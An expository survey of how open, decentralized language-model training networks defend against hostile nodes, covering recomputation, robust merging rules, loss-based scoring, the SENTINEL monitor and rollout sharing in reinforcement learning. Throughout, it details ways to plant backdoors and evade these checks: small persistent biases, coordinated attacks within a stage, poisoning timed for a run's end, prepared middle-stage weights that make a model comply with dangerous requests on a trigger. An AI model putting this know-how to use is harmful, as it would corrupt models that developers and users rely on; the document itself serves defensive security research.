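Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a way to settle disputes, developed at the decentralized AI company Gensyn. A client gives two nodes the same job, with the same starting weights, text and settings. If the results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, at least one node is wrong, and a referee with far less computing power than either node works out which. With a job of 8,000 steps, it could go like this:

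1. Every 400 steps, each node saves a checkpoint (its weights and other training state) and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the checkpoint changes.
2. The referee compares the two lists. The hashes match at step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
3. Both nodes rerun those 400 steps, this time with a checkpoint every 20 steps. The hashes match at step 5,040 and differ at step 5,060.
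4. Both nodes rerun those 20 steps with a checkpoint at every step. The first difference appears at step 5,047.
5. Both nodes break step 5,047 into its separate operations, mostly matrix multiplications, and publish hashes of the numbers that went into and came out of each one. The referee finds the first operation where the records differ.
6. If the nodes disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier record that both nodes accept. If they disagree only about the output, the referee does that one operation.

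Each checkpoint's hash combines the hashes of all the operations in the step before it, so a node can't change its account of the computation between one stage and the next. In this example each node reruns about 5% of the job. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The nodes also need a few hundred gigabytes of storage for 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model.

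The referee reaches the right result if at least one node is honest, whereas a majority vote needs more than half the nodes to be honest. If both nodes cheat, the client gets a wrong result. An operator with a quarter of a network's nodes would control both nodes in about 6% of randomly drawn pairs.

The method works only if honest nodes get identical numbers, but different graphics cards normally round differently. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes every card add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre card, and 374% longer on a T4, a smaller one. Since two nodes each do the whole job, even A100s need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs would need 10,000 times or more.

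The version of RepOps that Arun and colleagues tested ran on one graphics card per node and supported only 32-bit numbers. Their cards didn't have enough memory to train an 8-billion-parameter model that way. A Covenant-72B node spreads the model over at least eight cards. Gensyn's *Verde*, a summary for general readers, suggests that a program on a blockchain could act as referee, but Arun and colleagues point out that Ethereum's programs have no built-in support for the fractional numbers that models use.

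Recomputation also requires every node to follow one recipe exactly, and Covenant's developers want participants to be free to improve on it. The advantage of recomputation is that a node that adds its own poisoned text to the job will produce different hashes, even if the change to the model is tiny. Recomputation can't detect poison in the agreed text, because honest nodes train on that text too.

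### Merging updates so that outliers count for little

Most networks merge updates without recomputing them, so their security depends heavily on the merging rule. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single hostile node can set an average to any value. Suppose four honest nodes send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for some weight, for a total of 4. A hostile node trying to make the average of all five values −3.2 needs a total of −16, so it sends −20.

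Taking the median, the middle value for each weight, removes that power. Another defence is a norm limit, which shrinks any update whose overall size (its norm) exceeds a threshold. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It gives each update Vᵢ a score:

score(i) = sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

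Here n is the number of updates, f is the number of hostile nodes the rule should tolerate, and ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖ is the distance between two updates. Krum uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. It needs n to be greater than 2f + 2, so five nodes are enough to tolerate one hostile node. In that case, each score counts the two nearest neighbours. An honest 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while the −20 scores about 878. Krum ignores distant updates because colluding nodes could otherwise send a few extreme values to shift the group's centre, then place another hostile update there.

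| Merging rule | Result if the fifth node sends −20 | Result if it sends 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | 0.94 |
| Mean with a norm limit of 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The norm limit shrinks the −20 to −1.2. This prevents severe damage, but the update still points the wrong way and nearly halves the result.

Tor's median of relay speed measurements works well because only a few directory authorities, run by people the community trusts, contribute to it. In a training network open to anyone, it is much less certain that most participants are honest.

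### Why small errors get through

A hostile update of 0.7 is harder to filter out than one of −20. Honest updates also vary, so a filter strict enough to reject 0.7 may reject some of them too. The 0.7 lowers the mean from 1.0 to 0.94. The median stays at 1.0 only because two honest nodes sent 1.0. If the honest values had been 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1, the 0.7 would have lowered the median from 1.0 to 0.95.

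No merging rule can avoid this completely. Suppose four nodes send 1.0, one sends 0.7, and at most one of the five is hostile. The honest average is 1.0 if the node that sent 0.7 is hostile, and 0.925 if one of the others is. The rule gets the same five numbers in both cases, so it can't return the honest average in both.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, put a number on this. They take the squared distance between the merged update and the honest average, divide it by the variance of the honest updates, and look for the worst case. For any rule, the worst case is at least

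f / (n − 2f)

With 20 updates, five of them hostile, this is 0.5, so the merged update can be off by about 0.7 standard deviations of the honest updates. With nine hostile updates, it is 4.5, or about 2.1 standard deviations. Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages several low-scoring updates instead of using one, is robust. When MultiKrum averages n − f updates and fewer than a third of the nodes are hostile, its worst case is at least four times the general minimum.

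Krum has a further weakness with large models because it measures distance over the whole update. Suppose an update has a million weights and honest nodes vary by about 0.01 on each. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. An update that matches the honest average except in one weight, which is off by 5, is only about 11 away from each honest update. Krum would therefore select it over the honest ones. Taking the median of each weight separately would correct that weight, but it is less effective against small shifts spread over many weights.

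*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) tested Krum against a hostile node in a group of ten. Krum chose the hostile update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker achieved its goal, and the model still performed well on ordinary data.

### Bias that adds up, and what a node's history adds

Random variation among the honest nodes mostly cancels out over many rounds, but a bias in one direction accumulates. If the fifth node sends 0.7 in every round, it lowers the mean by 0.06 each time. After 100 rounds the weight has drifted by 6, while the honest nodes' random variation adds up to only about 0.3. If the drift makes the model worse at ordinary text, the honest nodes' later updates will push the weight back, but they do little to correct a drift that creates a backdoor.

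A network can use the same arithmetic to catch the attacker. In the example, a node that sends 0.9 in every round looks ordinary in any single round, since an honest node also sent 0.9. But the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so an honest node's average over 25 rounds will usually fall within about 0.03 of 1.0, and an average of 0.9 stands out clearly. Some defences therefore have each node send a running average of its updates, a technique known as client momentum.

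A node's past updates are limited evidence of whether it is hostile. Judging nodes by their average update assumes that honest nodes train on similar data, because an honest node with unusual text also has an unusual average. A new node has no history, and an operator with a bad record can rejoin under a new name. Some attackers will also build up a good record before they attack, as the operators behind the 2014 attack on Tor did.

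### What Bant claims about hostile majorities

The median and Krum need most nodes to be honest. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, claim to manage even when most are hostile. Their server keeps a small set of trusted data. For each update, it tries the update on the model and measures how far the loss on that data falls. It then sets the node's trust score, the weight of its update in the merge:

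new score = (1 − β) × old score + β × (this node's improvement / all nodes' improvements)

An update that raises the loss counts as zero improvement. The setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly earlier scores fade. If β is 0.5 and three nodes start at 0.33 each, with improvements of 0.03, 0.01 and zero, their new scores are about 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The third node keeps part of its score, which protects an honest node that has one bad round. A node that turned hostile would also keep its influence for a while, so the server leaves out any update that raised the loss in the current round.

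According to Molodtsov and colleagues, Bant needs only one honest node. An earlier version of their paper, *Trial and Trust* (2025), reports a test on heart recordings from five hospitals, four of them hostile. On a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is perfect, Bant scored 0.946 under attack and 0.953 without one. Ordinary averaging scored 0.197 under attack. The attack still lowered Bant's F1 score, another measure of accuracy, from 0.830 to 0.676.

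Those are strong results against a hostile majority, but they depend on trusted data held by a server that must be completely trustworthy. The models were also tiny compared with a language model, and none of the five kinds of attack tested was a backdoor.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet, the system behind the 1.2-billion-parameter run and Covenant-72B, also judges updates by their effect on the loss. Lidin and colleagues describe how it worked in the smaller run:

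1. Each node gets its own portion of text for the round. It must train on that portion and may train on more. It then posts its pseudo-gradient before a deadline.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many nodes. It looks at whether the pseudo-gradient arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a tiny sample of the node's weights with its own to see whether the node has fallen out of step.
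3. For a few randomly chosen nodes, the validator measures the model's loss on random text, applies that node's pseudo-gradient alone with a small step, and measures again. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the node's loss score is 0.003.
4. The validator repeats the measurement on the node's assigned text. A node that really trained on that text should lower the loss more there than on random text. A node that copied someone else's pseudo-gradient should show no such difference. A running average of these comparisons becomes the node's compliance score, and every failed quick check cuts it by a quarter.
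5. Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a node that always does the same thing. The validator therefore ranks the nodes it has just tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The ratings persist from round to round.
6. The node's final score is its rating times its compliance score. The validator merges the updates of the top-scoring nodes (15 in the smaller run) with equal weight.

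The loss score is L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ), where θ is the current weights, Δ is the pseudo-gradient, and β here is the size of the trial step.

The validator also evens out the updates' sizes before merging them, because one enormous pseudo-gradient could wreck the model before its sender's rating fell. Lidin and colleagues scaled the updates in Covenant-72B relative to their median norm. In the five-node example, the median size is 1.0, so the −20 becomes −1.0 and the mean is about 0.6 instead of −3.2.

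Gauntlet pays nodes roughly in proportion to the square of their score. Ten nodes that score 1 each would earn 10 units between them, while one node that scores 10 would earn 100, so operators who want money have a reason to run one strong node instead of many weak ones. The payment rule does less to deter saboteurs, because every merged update has the same weight. An attacker who wants influence does better with several nodes that each score just high enough to have their updates merged.

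Some updates are merged without a loss test. In the smaller run, the validators could test only five nodes per round, so at least ten of the 15 merged updates were accepted based on past ratings and the quick checks. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to hostile behaviour it doesn't detect, and to a single bad update from a node that hasn't lost its rating yet.

### The 1.2-billion run and Covenant-72B

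The smaller run lasted 20,000 rounds and used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens. The finished model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short passage.

At least 70 different nodes contributed to Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues compared it with models trained in data centres and with INTELLECT-1. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

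| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72B | 65B | 70B | 10B |
| Training tokens | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T | 1T |
| Where trained | Internet, open to anyone | Data centre | Data centre | Internet, approved nodes |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
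| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models of its size, although Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the models were trained on different text. That is impressive for a run that strangers could join. It also means that any attempt to ruin the model failed.

Lidin and colleagues report no test with planted attackers in either run. They did simulate a node that had fallen three rounds behind and another that trained on twice the usual amount of text, and the ratings separated both from an ordinary node. They also write that evening out the updates' sizes greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine nodes, but they give no figures. We can't tell from the live runs how many hostile updates arrived or how many got through.

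### Why a loss test can miss a backdoor

Gauntlet's loss test uses text that almost certainly doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger. A node can do all its assigned work, also train on a little poisoned text, and earn a good score, because most of its update improves the model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested, while 100 were too few. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

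Those documents total about 420,000 tokens. A Covenant-72B node trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round (30 steps of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long), so all of them would have fitted into less than 4% of one node's work for one round. It is unclear whether they would have been enough to create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues spread their documents evenly through conventional training runs, and found that the backdoor in a related experiment slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. In Covenant-72B, each update was also heavily compressed and then averaged with about 16 others, which might weaken a backdoor too.

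Later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor planted in pre-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the models' pre-training text, then used only clean data to train them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion one, so in this range larger models were more vulnerable. With the other trigger, the 4-billion model reached only 10.5%.

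Ordinary tests did not reveal this. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. The poisoned models never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks. Covenant-72B's good benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that it has no backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same 0.1% share was enough for three of four attack goals to survive later training.

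These experiments put the poison in the training data, but a hostile node can also put it directly into its update. Even a node that holds only some middle layers of a split model can plant a backdoor, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026). If a node trained on text it wasn't assigned, recomputing its work from the assigned text will expose it. But if the poison is in the public web text that every node uses, the nodes will pass every check, and the network has to screen its data instead. Hu and colleagues doubt that screening will catch everything, and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

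### Recomputing a sample of training steps

Recomputation catches what a loss test can't, so a network could recompute a random sample of the work, as inference networks do. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with 100 trainers, half of them hostile. The model's owner picked one trainer for each step. Hostile trainers planted a backdoor that made a small image model mislabel pictures with a certain patch of pixels.

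Honest training steps gradually remove a backdoor, but they were not a sufficient defence in the setting that Seddik and colleagues used to check their theory. Two hostile steps in a row planted the backdoor, and removing it took 28 honest steps in a row. When half of the trainers are hostile, the chance that the next 28 steps are all honest is about 1 in 270 million. If only a tenth are hostile, it is about 5%.

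The owner then checked 10% of the steps, rejected the bad ones, and made each trainer it caught 20% less likely to be picked again. After 10,000 steps, the backdoor worked on 7.2% of triggered pictures, compared with 99.5% without the checks. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed at about 80%, and training took less than 3% longer.

The simulation is simpler than a real network in several ways. The checker was simulated, with an assumed 90% detection rate, and each check was assumed to take about 30% as much work as a training step. The small model had only 10 kinds of picture to learn. A network like Covenant-72B also merges about 17 updates at once. If half of its nodes were hostile, nearly every round would include hostile updates, though the honest ones would dilute them.

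The cost still looks bearable. Recomputing 10% of Covenant-72B's merged updates in full would have kept about two extra nodes busy and cost roughly $100 an hour by Cruz's estimate. Comparing the results is harder. A Covenant-72B update comes from at least eight cards working together, and an honest rerun may differ slightly from the original. If the validator tolerates small differences, an attacker may be able to plant a bias small enough to pass.

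Seddik and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know when training will end. Otherwise hostile trainers could plant the backdoor in the last few steps, when no honest training would follow to remove it. Covenant-72B had a target number of tokens, so participants who knew the target could have estimated the end date. Recomputing every update in the last 100 of the run's roughly 5,500 rounds would have added less than 2% to the computation. Covenant's developers fine-tuned the model afterwards on 14.8 billion tokens, away from the open network, but Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived clean training of that kind.

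## Checking nodes that each hold part of a model

Gauntlet's loss test needs a complete copy of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only one *stage*, a group of neighbouring layers. A validator can't measure what one stage contributes without all the others, and the Pluralis design is meant to keep any participant from having them all. Updates are also the smaller part of what a node sends out. The rest is activations and gradients for the neighbouring stages, and a hostile node can falsify either.

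### Why merging rules do not fit

The median protects a merge because honest pseudo-gradients all estimate the same change to the model. Activations, however, are specific to the text being processed. If one node in stage 3 is processing a recipe while another processes a court ruling, their activations should differ, and a blend would represent neither text. Stage 4 needs the recipe's activations unchanged, so the network can only accept or reject them.

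Merging rules are still useful because nodes in the same stage regularly average their weights. SENTINEL, the checking method that Pluralis Research published in March 2026, relies on other defences to protect that average. In tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, SENTINEL detected attacks about as well when combined with Krum, a merging rule, as it did alone.

False activations can ruin a model quickly. In one test, hostile nodes sent zeros instead of activations, and the loss rose from 3.8 to 11.8, about what a model would score by guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Sending zeros instead of gradients raised the loss only to 3.9, although sending ones raised it to 10.6. Activations are usually the better target for an attacker because they are much larger numbers, which leaves more room to distort them. A false activation also affects all later layers in the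 forward pass and then every layer in the backward pass, while a false gradient affects only the layers before it.

A hostile node can also make honest nodes look faulty. If a node in stage 4 distorts its activations, the honest nodes in stages 5, 6 and 7 compute with the distorted numbers, and their output looks wrong too. False gradients do the same to earlier stages. A check that judged each node only by its output would therefore ban honest nodes.

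### How SENTINEL works

SENTINEL puts trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. In a network like Agora, the trainers can act as verifiers because every activation and gradient already passes through them.

1. Only honest nodes take part at first, for 1,000 steps in most of the tests. During this warm-up the verifiers collect statistics on normal activations and gradients at each stage.
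2. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations and another of the gradients. At every step, the first moves a tenth of the way towards the mean of the newest activations, and the second moves a fifth of the way towards the newest gradients.
3. When a node sends its output, the verifier measures the distance from the running average in four ways. It takes the average size of the differences, a squared distance after putting both on the same scale, and the share of values whose sign has flipped. The fourth, the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, compares how the values are spread out instead of matching them one by one.
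4. The verifier compares each distance with the normal range of the past 100 steps, and flags the node if any of the four falls outside it.
5. After a flag, the verifiers at later stages stop counting anomalies in that batch against the nodes there. On the way back, the verifiers send the affected nodes the running average of the gradients instead of the real ones. The flagged node keeps receiving plausible numbers, so its operator can't tell that anything has happened.
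6. Each flag adds one violation to the node's record. Five violations lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation. A distance 100 times over the limit leads to a ban at once.

The normal range comes from quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the recent distances. If these are q₁ and q₃, the verifier flags a node when

|distance − median| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

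Suppose the quartiles are 0.08 and 0.12, the median is 0.10 and k is 1.5. The limit is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, so distances from 0.04 to 0.16 count as normal. The verifier flags a node with a distance of 0.17 and accepts one with 0.15. It also flags a distance of 0.03, because output that stays unusually close to the average is suspicious too.

The verifier also adjusts k. If too many recent normal distances fall outside the range, it raises k in small steps (10% each in the main tests). Two such steps would bring k to about 1.82 and the upper limit to just under 0.173, so the node with a distance of 0.17 would pass.

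Training sometimes changes the activations of a whole stage even when no node is misbehaving. If a verifier flags more than half of the nodes in a stage at once, it assumes this has happened and drops the flags. Attackers who control most of a stage could therefore avoid punishment by misbehaving at the same time.

### What the tests found

Most tests used a 600-million-parameter model split into 16 stages with eight nodes each, 128 in all, simulated on data-centre cards. Dolatabadi and colleagues made two of every eight nodes hostile and ran more than 75 attack setups, mainly 24 kinds of attack on each of three text collections. In some attacks, nodes sent constants, random numbers or results from 100 steps earlier, as a node might if it wanted payment without doing the work. SENTINEL caught every node that sent these in the tested setups, with few false alarms.

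The harder tests used a mixture of attacks, and three of every eight nodes were hostile. On one text collection, the reported rates imply that SENTINEL flagged 36 of 39 hostile nodes and seven honest ones. Its *recall*, the share of hostile nodes it flagged, was 92%, and its *precision*, the share of flagged nodes that were hostile, was 84%. The *F1 score*, which combines the two into one number, was 88%.

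| Test | Recall | Precision | F1 | Final loss (without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, zeros as activations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.81 (3.82) |
| 0.6B, mixed attacks | 92% | 84% | 88% | 3.83 (3.82) |
| 0.6B, 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | none caught | 0% | 3.99 (3.82) |
| 1.2B, old activations | 100% | 38% | 55% | 3.77 (3.72) |
| 4B on 176 nodes, mixed activation attacks | 69% | 95% | 80% | 3.71 (3.67) |

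Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 90% in their introduction and above 85% in their conclusion. Scores for many individual attacks reached those levels, but scores on the largest model didn't, and some attacks had a score of zero. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of every eight nodes that SENTINEL flagged in the test with old activations were honest. The researchers had done little tuning for that model, so better settings might help, but an operator would have to find them before strangers joined.

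The SENTINEL paper argues that the attacks its method misses do little harm. It also proves that a node that stays under a fixed limit can shift the final model only by an amount proportional to that limit, but the proof doesn't show that this shift is small. Flipping 1% of the gradient signs went unnoticed and left the loss at 3.99. That corresponds to choosing among about 54 equally likely next tokens, compared with about 46 without an attack. In two other tests, repeating the run with different random seeds changed the loss by less than 0.01, so this is a real drop in quality.

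The method needs the running average. In a test with old activations, when the verifier compared nodes with the current step's average instead, it still caught every hostile node, but only three of every 13 nodes it flagged were hostile, and the loss rose to 6.2. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, keeps a copy of the running average and slowly pushes the average in a chosen direction. SENTINEL caught all of these nodes because the honest nodes had more influence on the average than the attackers.

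A simpler defence is to have half of the nodes repeat the other half's work. This catches every attack in the comparison, but cuts the speed from 13,000 to about 6,500 tokens a second. Checking a random sample of the work would take less computation, but Dolatabadi and colleagues reject it because some attacks wreck the model within a few steps.

The most realistic test ran on 128 separate cloud machines, with 32 trainers acting as verifiers. Training stayed stable, and SENTINEL detected two-thirds of the hostile nodes and flagged no honest ones. Because the trainers send each batch to whichever nodes are free, a hostile node that escapes detection will eventually handle batches from every trainer and distort all of their running averages. The trainers could then flag every honest node in a stage.

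All of these runs were short. The 4-billion-parameter run covered about 500 million tokens, a thousandth of what Pluralis-8B trained on. We don't know how many honest nodes SENTINEL would ban over 40 days.

### An honest majority in every stage

SENTINEL needs honest verifiers and an honest warm-up, as well as honest first and last stages and an honest majority in every stage between them. The first and last stages handle the text and compute the loss, so anyone who controlled them could poison the data directly without sending suspicious activations.

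The majority condition is the hardest to guarantee. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for the number of hostile nodes, b, that a network can tolerate if it places nodes at random:

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

Here d is the number of nodes per stage, p is the number of stages, and ε is the accepted risk that some stage lacks an honest majority. With 16 stages, 100 nodes in each and a 5% risk, the network can tolerate 528 hostile nodes out of 1,600. With eight nodes per stage, as in most of the tests, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. If each node has a 25% chance of being hostile, the exact probability is 79% that at least one of 13 middle stages lacks an honest majority, with four or more hostile nodes out of eight.

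The Pluralis-8B run came close to meeting these assumptions. According to Avraham and colleagues, only Pluralis's own nodes took part in the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps. After that, Pluralis kept the first and last stages to itself and ran four nodes in each of the five middle stages, where up to about 12 outside nodes could join them. With 12 outside nodes in a stage, eight would have had to be hostile to make up half of it. If a quarter of the outside nodes had been hostile, the chance of that happening in at least one of the five stages would have been about 1.4%.

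That protection was expensive. Pluralis supplied 44 of the roughly 104 nodes that had graphics cards. The run also used 745 trainers at a time, and SENTINEL would require all of them to be trusted. The trainers would cost about $115 an hour at the price Dolatabadi and colleagues give, 15 cents an hour each. That is as much as 90 consumer cards at Cruz's price. But the network needs trainers anyway, so using them as verifiers would add little cost.

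It is unclear whether the run used SENTINEL. Avraham and colleagues mainly describe safeguards for admitting nodes. One server checks that each newcomer runs unmodified software, then issues a signed pass that expires unless the server renews it. The software check is hard to enforce on someone else's computer, because the owner may be able to change the program after the check. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly inspect a node after it joins or confirm that it is doing its work.

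### A backdoor from one middle stage

SENTINEL is meant to stop attacks that disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats they don't address. Researchers from Gensyn and several universities describe a backdoor attack from a single middle node in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, published in April 2026.

The researchers split Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter chat model, into four stages of four layers, with one node per stage, and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The hostile node held the second stage, so it handled neither the text nor the model's answers. Before the run, the attacker had trained a private copy of the public starting model, changing only the second stage, until the copy complied with dangerous requests that contained a trigger word. During the run, the hostile node blended the second-stage weights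 from this copy into its own in small steps.

With the trigger in the prompt, the share of safe answers to dangerous requests fell from 80% to 6%. The 80% was fairly low because fine-tuning on finance conversations caused some unsafe behaviour even without an attack. The model's loss on held-out conversations hardly changed, so an organiser who watched only the loss would have missed the attack. The researchers then gave the model extra safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the dangerous requests. When they added all the prepared weights at the start instead of in instalments, the safety training removed the backdoor.

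The backdoor study leaves defences to later work, and nobody seems to have published a test of SENTINEL, or of a similar monitor, against this attack. SENTINEL would probably miss it. The hostile node sends the true output of its altered weights, which is probably close to normal on ordinary text. In the experiment the stage had only one node, so a running average would have consisted entirely of the attacker's output. The instalments came 25 steps apart, so by the time of each new one, only about 7% (0.9²⁵) of the running average would still date from before the previous one.

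A stage with several nodes would be harder to attack, because averaging the weights dilutes what one node adds, though how much this helps is also untested. Agora gives a node's weights more influence the more passages the node reports having processed since the last average. An attacker could exploit this by overstating its count, as relays could overstate their bandwidth when Tor trusted their own reports. The trainers' records would be a safer source for the count.

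The attacker also needs the complete starting model, to train a full private copy in advance. This is easy to get for most fine-tuning, which starts from a public model. It is harder in pre-training, because the weights start out random and change constantly, and in the Pluralis design an outsider shouldn't have the other stages. This version of the attack is therefore mainly a danger to networks that fine-tune public models. Assigning stages at random would not stop it, since an attacker can prepare altered weights for every possible stage.

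*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) addresses a related problem in networks where nodes fine-tune small add-ons to a model, called adapters, and exchange them with their neighbours. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on the attacker's direct neighbours 48% to 63% of the time on average. The paper's detector, CHORUS, has each node test the adapters it receives for signs of a planted refusal, and the nodes then share their results. A node can run these tests because it has the whole model to attach the adapter to, but the owner of a single stage does not.

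Recomputing a stage's work looks more promising. A checker could take a node's weights from before a training step, rerun the step on the activations and gradients that the node received, and compare the result with the node's new weights. The prepared weights would show up as a change that the training data can't explain. In Pluralis-8B, checking one node's step would require storing roughly 230 MB of compressed inputs and several gigabytes of weights, so recording a random sample of steps should be practical. The checker would have to tolerate small rounding differences between cards, but an instalment large enough to build a backdoor is probably much bigger. SENTINEL could then handle the attacks that do their damage within a few steps, leaving the slow ones to recomputation.

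### Why Tor has no verifiers between relays

Tor has no trusted party between its relays, and the directory authorities never handle users' traffic. Anyone who watched every connection between relays could link users to the websites they visit, which Tor is designed to prevent.

A training run on public text has no such secret to protect, so a verifier can inspect everything that passes between stages, which is an advantage over Tor. That advantage disappears if the participants train on private text, because whoever runs the verifiers can then read it.

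Tor's example is more useful for deciding how much power a verifier should have. In the version of SENTINEL for separate machines, the trainers record violations in a shared table, and the first trainer to find too many against a node bans it for everyone. One compromised trainer could therefore get an honest node banned by reporting false violations. By contrast, a majority of Tor's directory authorities must agree to remove a relay.

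A training network could likewise require reports from several trainers before it bans a node. This would delay bans only slightly. In the Pluralis-8B run, each middle node processed roughly 130 passages per step, and a step took about 50 seconds. Each trainer had only one passage in progress at a time, so a hostile node would have dealt with dozens of trainers within a minute.

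## Checking text submitted for reinforcement learning

Nodes that improve a model by reinforcement learning can work together by sending one another written answers of a few kilobytes each, without exchanging weights, activations or pseudo-gradients. The merging rules from pre-training don't work here because written answers have no median. Instead, a node has to decide whether to train on each answer.

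### How nodes share rollouts

The usual reinforcement learning method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which a model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had strangers' machines generate these answers, called rollouts, and used separate nodes to train on them.

*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade et al., 2025) describes a looser design from Gensyn in which every node trains its own model. A node sends out some of its questions as plain text, along with the correct final answers and its own rollouts. Other nodes score the rollouts themselves and train on them as if their own models had written them. A careful node would also check the final answers it receives, since a hostile sender could supply false ones.

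In a test with eight small models, taking half of the training answers from other nodes raised the total reward by 94%. Amico and colleagues at first gave a separate reward for correct formatting, but dropped it because the correct format spread through the group almost immediately, and a bad habit can spread in the same way. In a later public demonstration with thousands of volunteers' nodes, the nodes picked one another's answers at random, with no filter.

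Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In the first, all nodes answer the same questions, so each group of answers comes from several nodes. In the second, each node chooses its own questions and writes whole groups of answers alone. A hostile node has more power in the second case because its answers are not mixed with honest ones.

### One score for every token

GRPO scores each answer by comparing it with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

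A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four nodes each write three answers to the same question, and one node is hostile. Six of the 12 answers are correct, including the hostile node's three, each of which opens with a planted phrase. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1.

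When an answer has a positive advantage, training raises the probability of every token in it. All the tokens share one score, so the planted phrase gets the same credit as the arithmetic that solved the problem. A harmful instruction or a line of unsafe code would get the same credit.

The three answers that start with the phrase have a combined advantage of +3, while the nine honest answers, three correct and six wrong, have a combined advantage of −3. The update therefore makes the phrase more likely and the ordinary openings less likely, although the phrase did nothing to help solve the problem. Training also moves improbable tokens more than probable ones. A word the model already writes 99% of the time has almost no room to rise, while a phrase it would never have written gets nearly the full update.

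The attack weakens as the honest models improve. If 11 of the 12 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of only about 0.3. If all 12 are correct, each has an advantage of zero and the models learn nothing from the group.

### Rewards that look only at the final answer

This attack works because the reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that recent studies of training with automatically checked rewards almost exclusively reward the final answer. For programming tasks, the reward depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that failing such a check is evidence that the answer is wrong, but passing all the checks means only that they detected no errors of the kinds they cover.

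Tor's volunteers face the same limit when they test exit relays. A test that only checks whether an exit can connect to a website will pass an exit that alters unencrypted pages. Fetching a page with known contents is a better test, but it misses an exit that alters only other pages, such as those of a few cryptocurrency sites. HTTPS still gives users some protection because it covers every byte the exit passes on.

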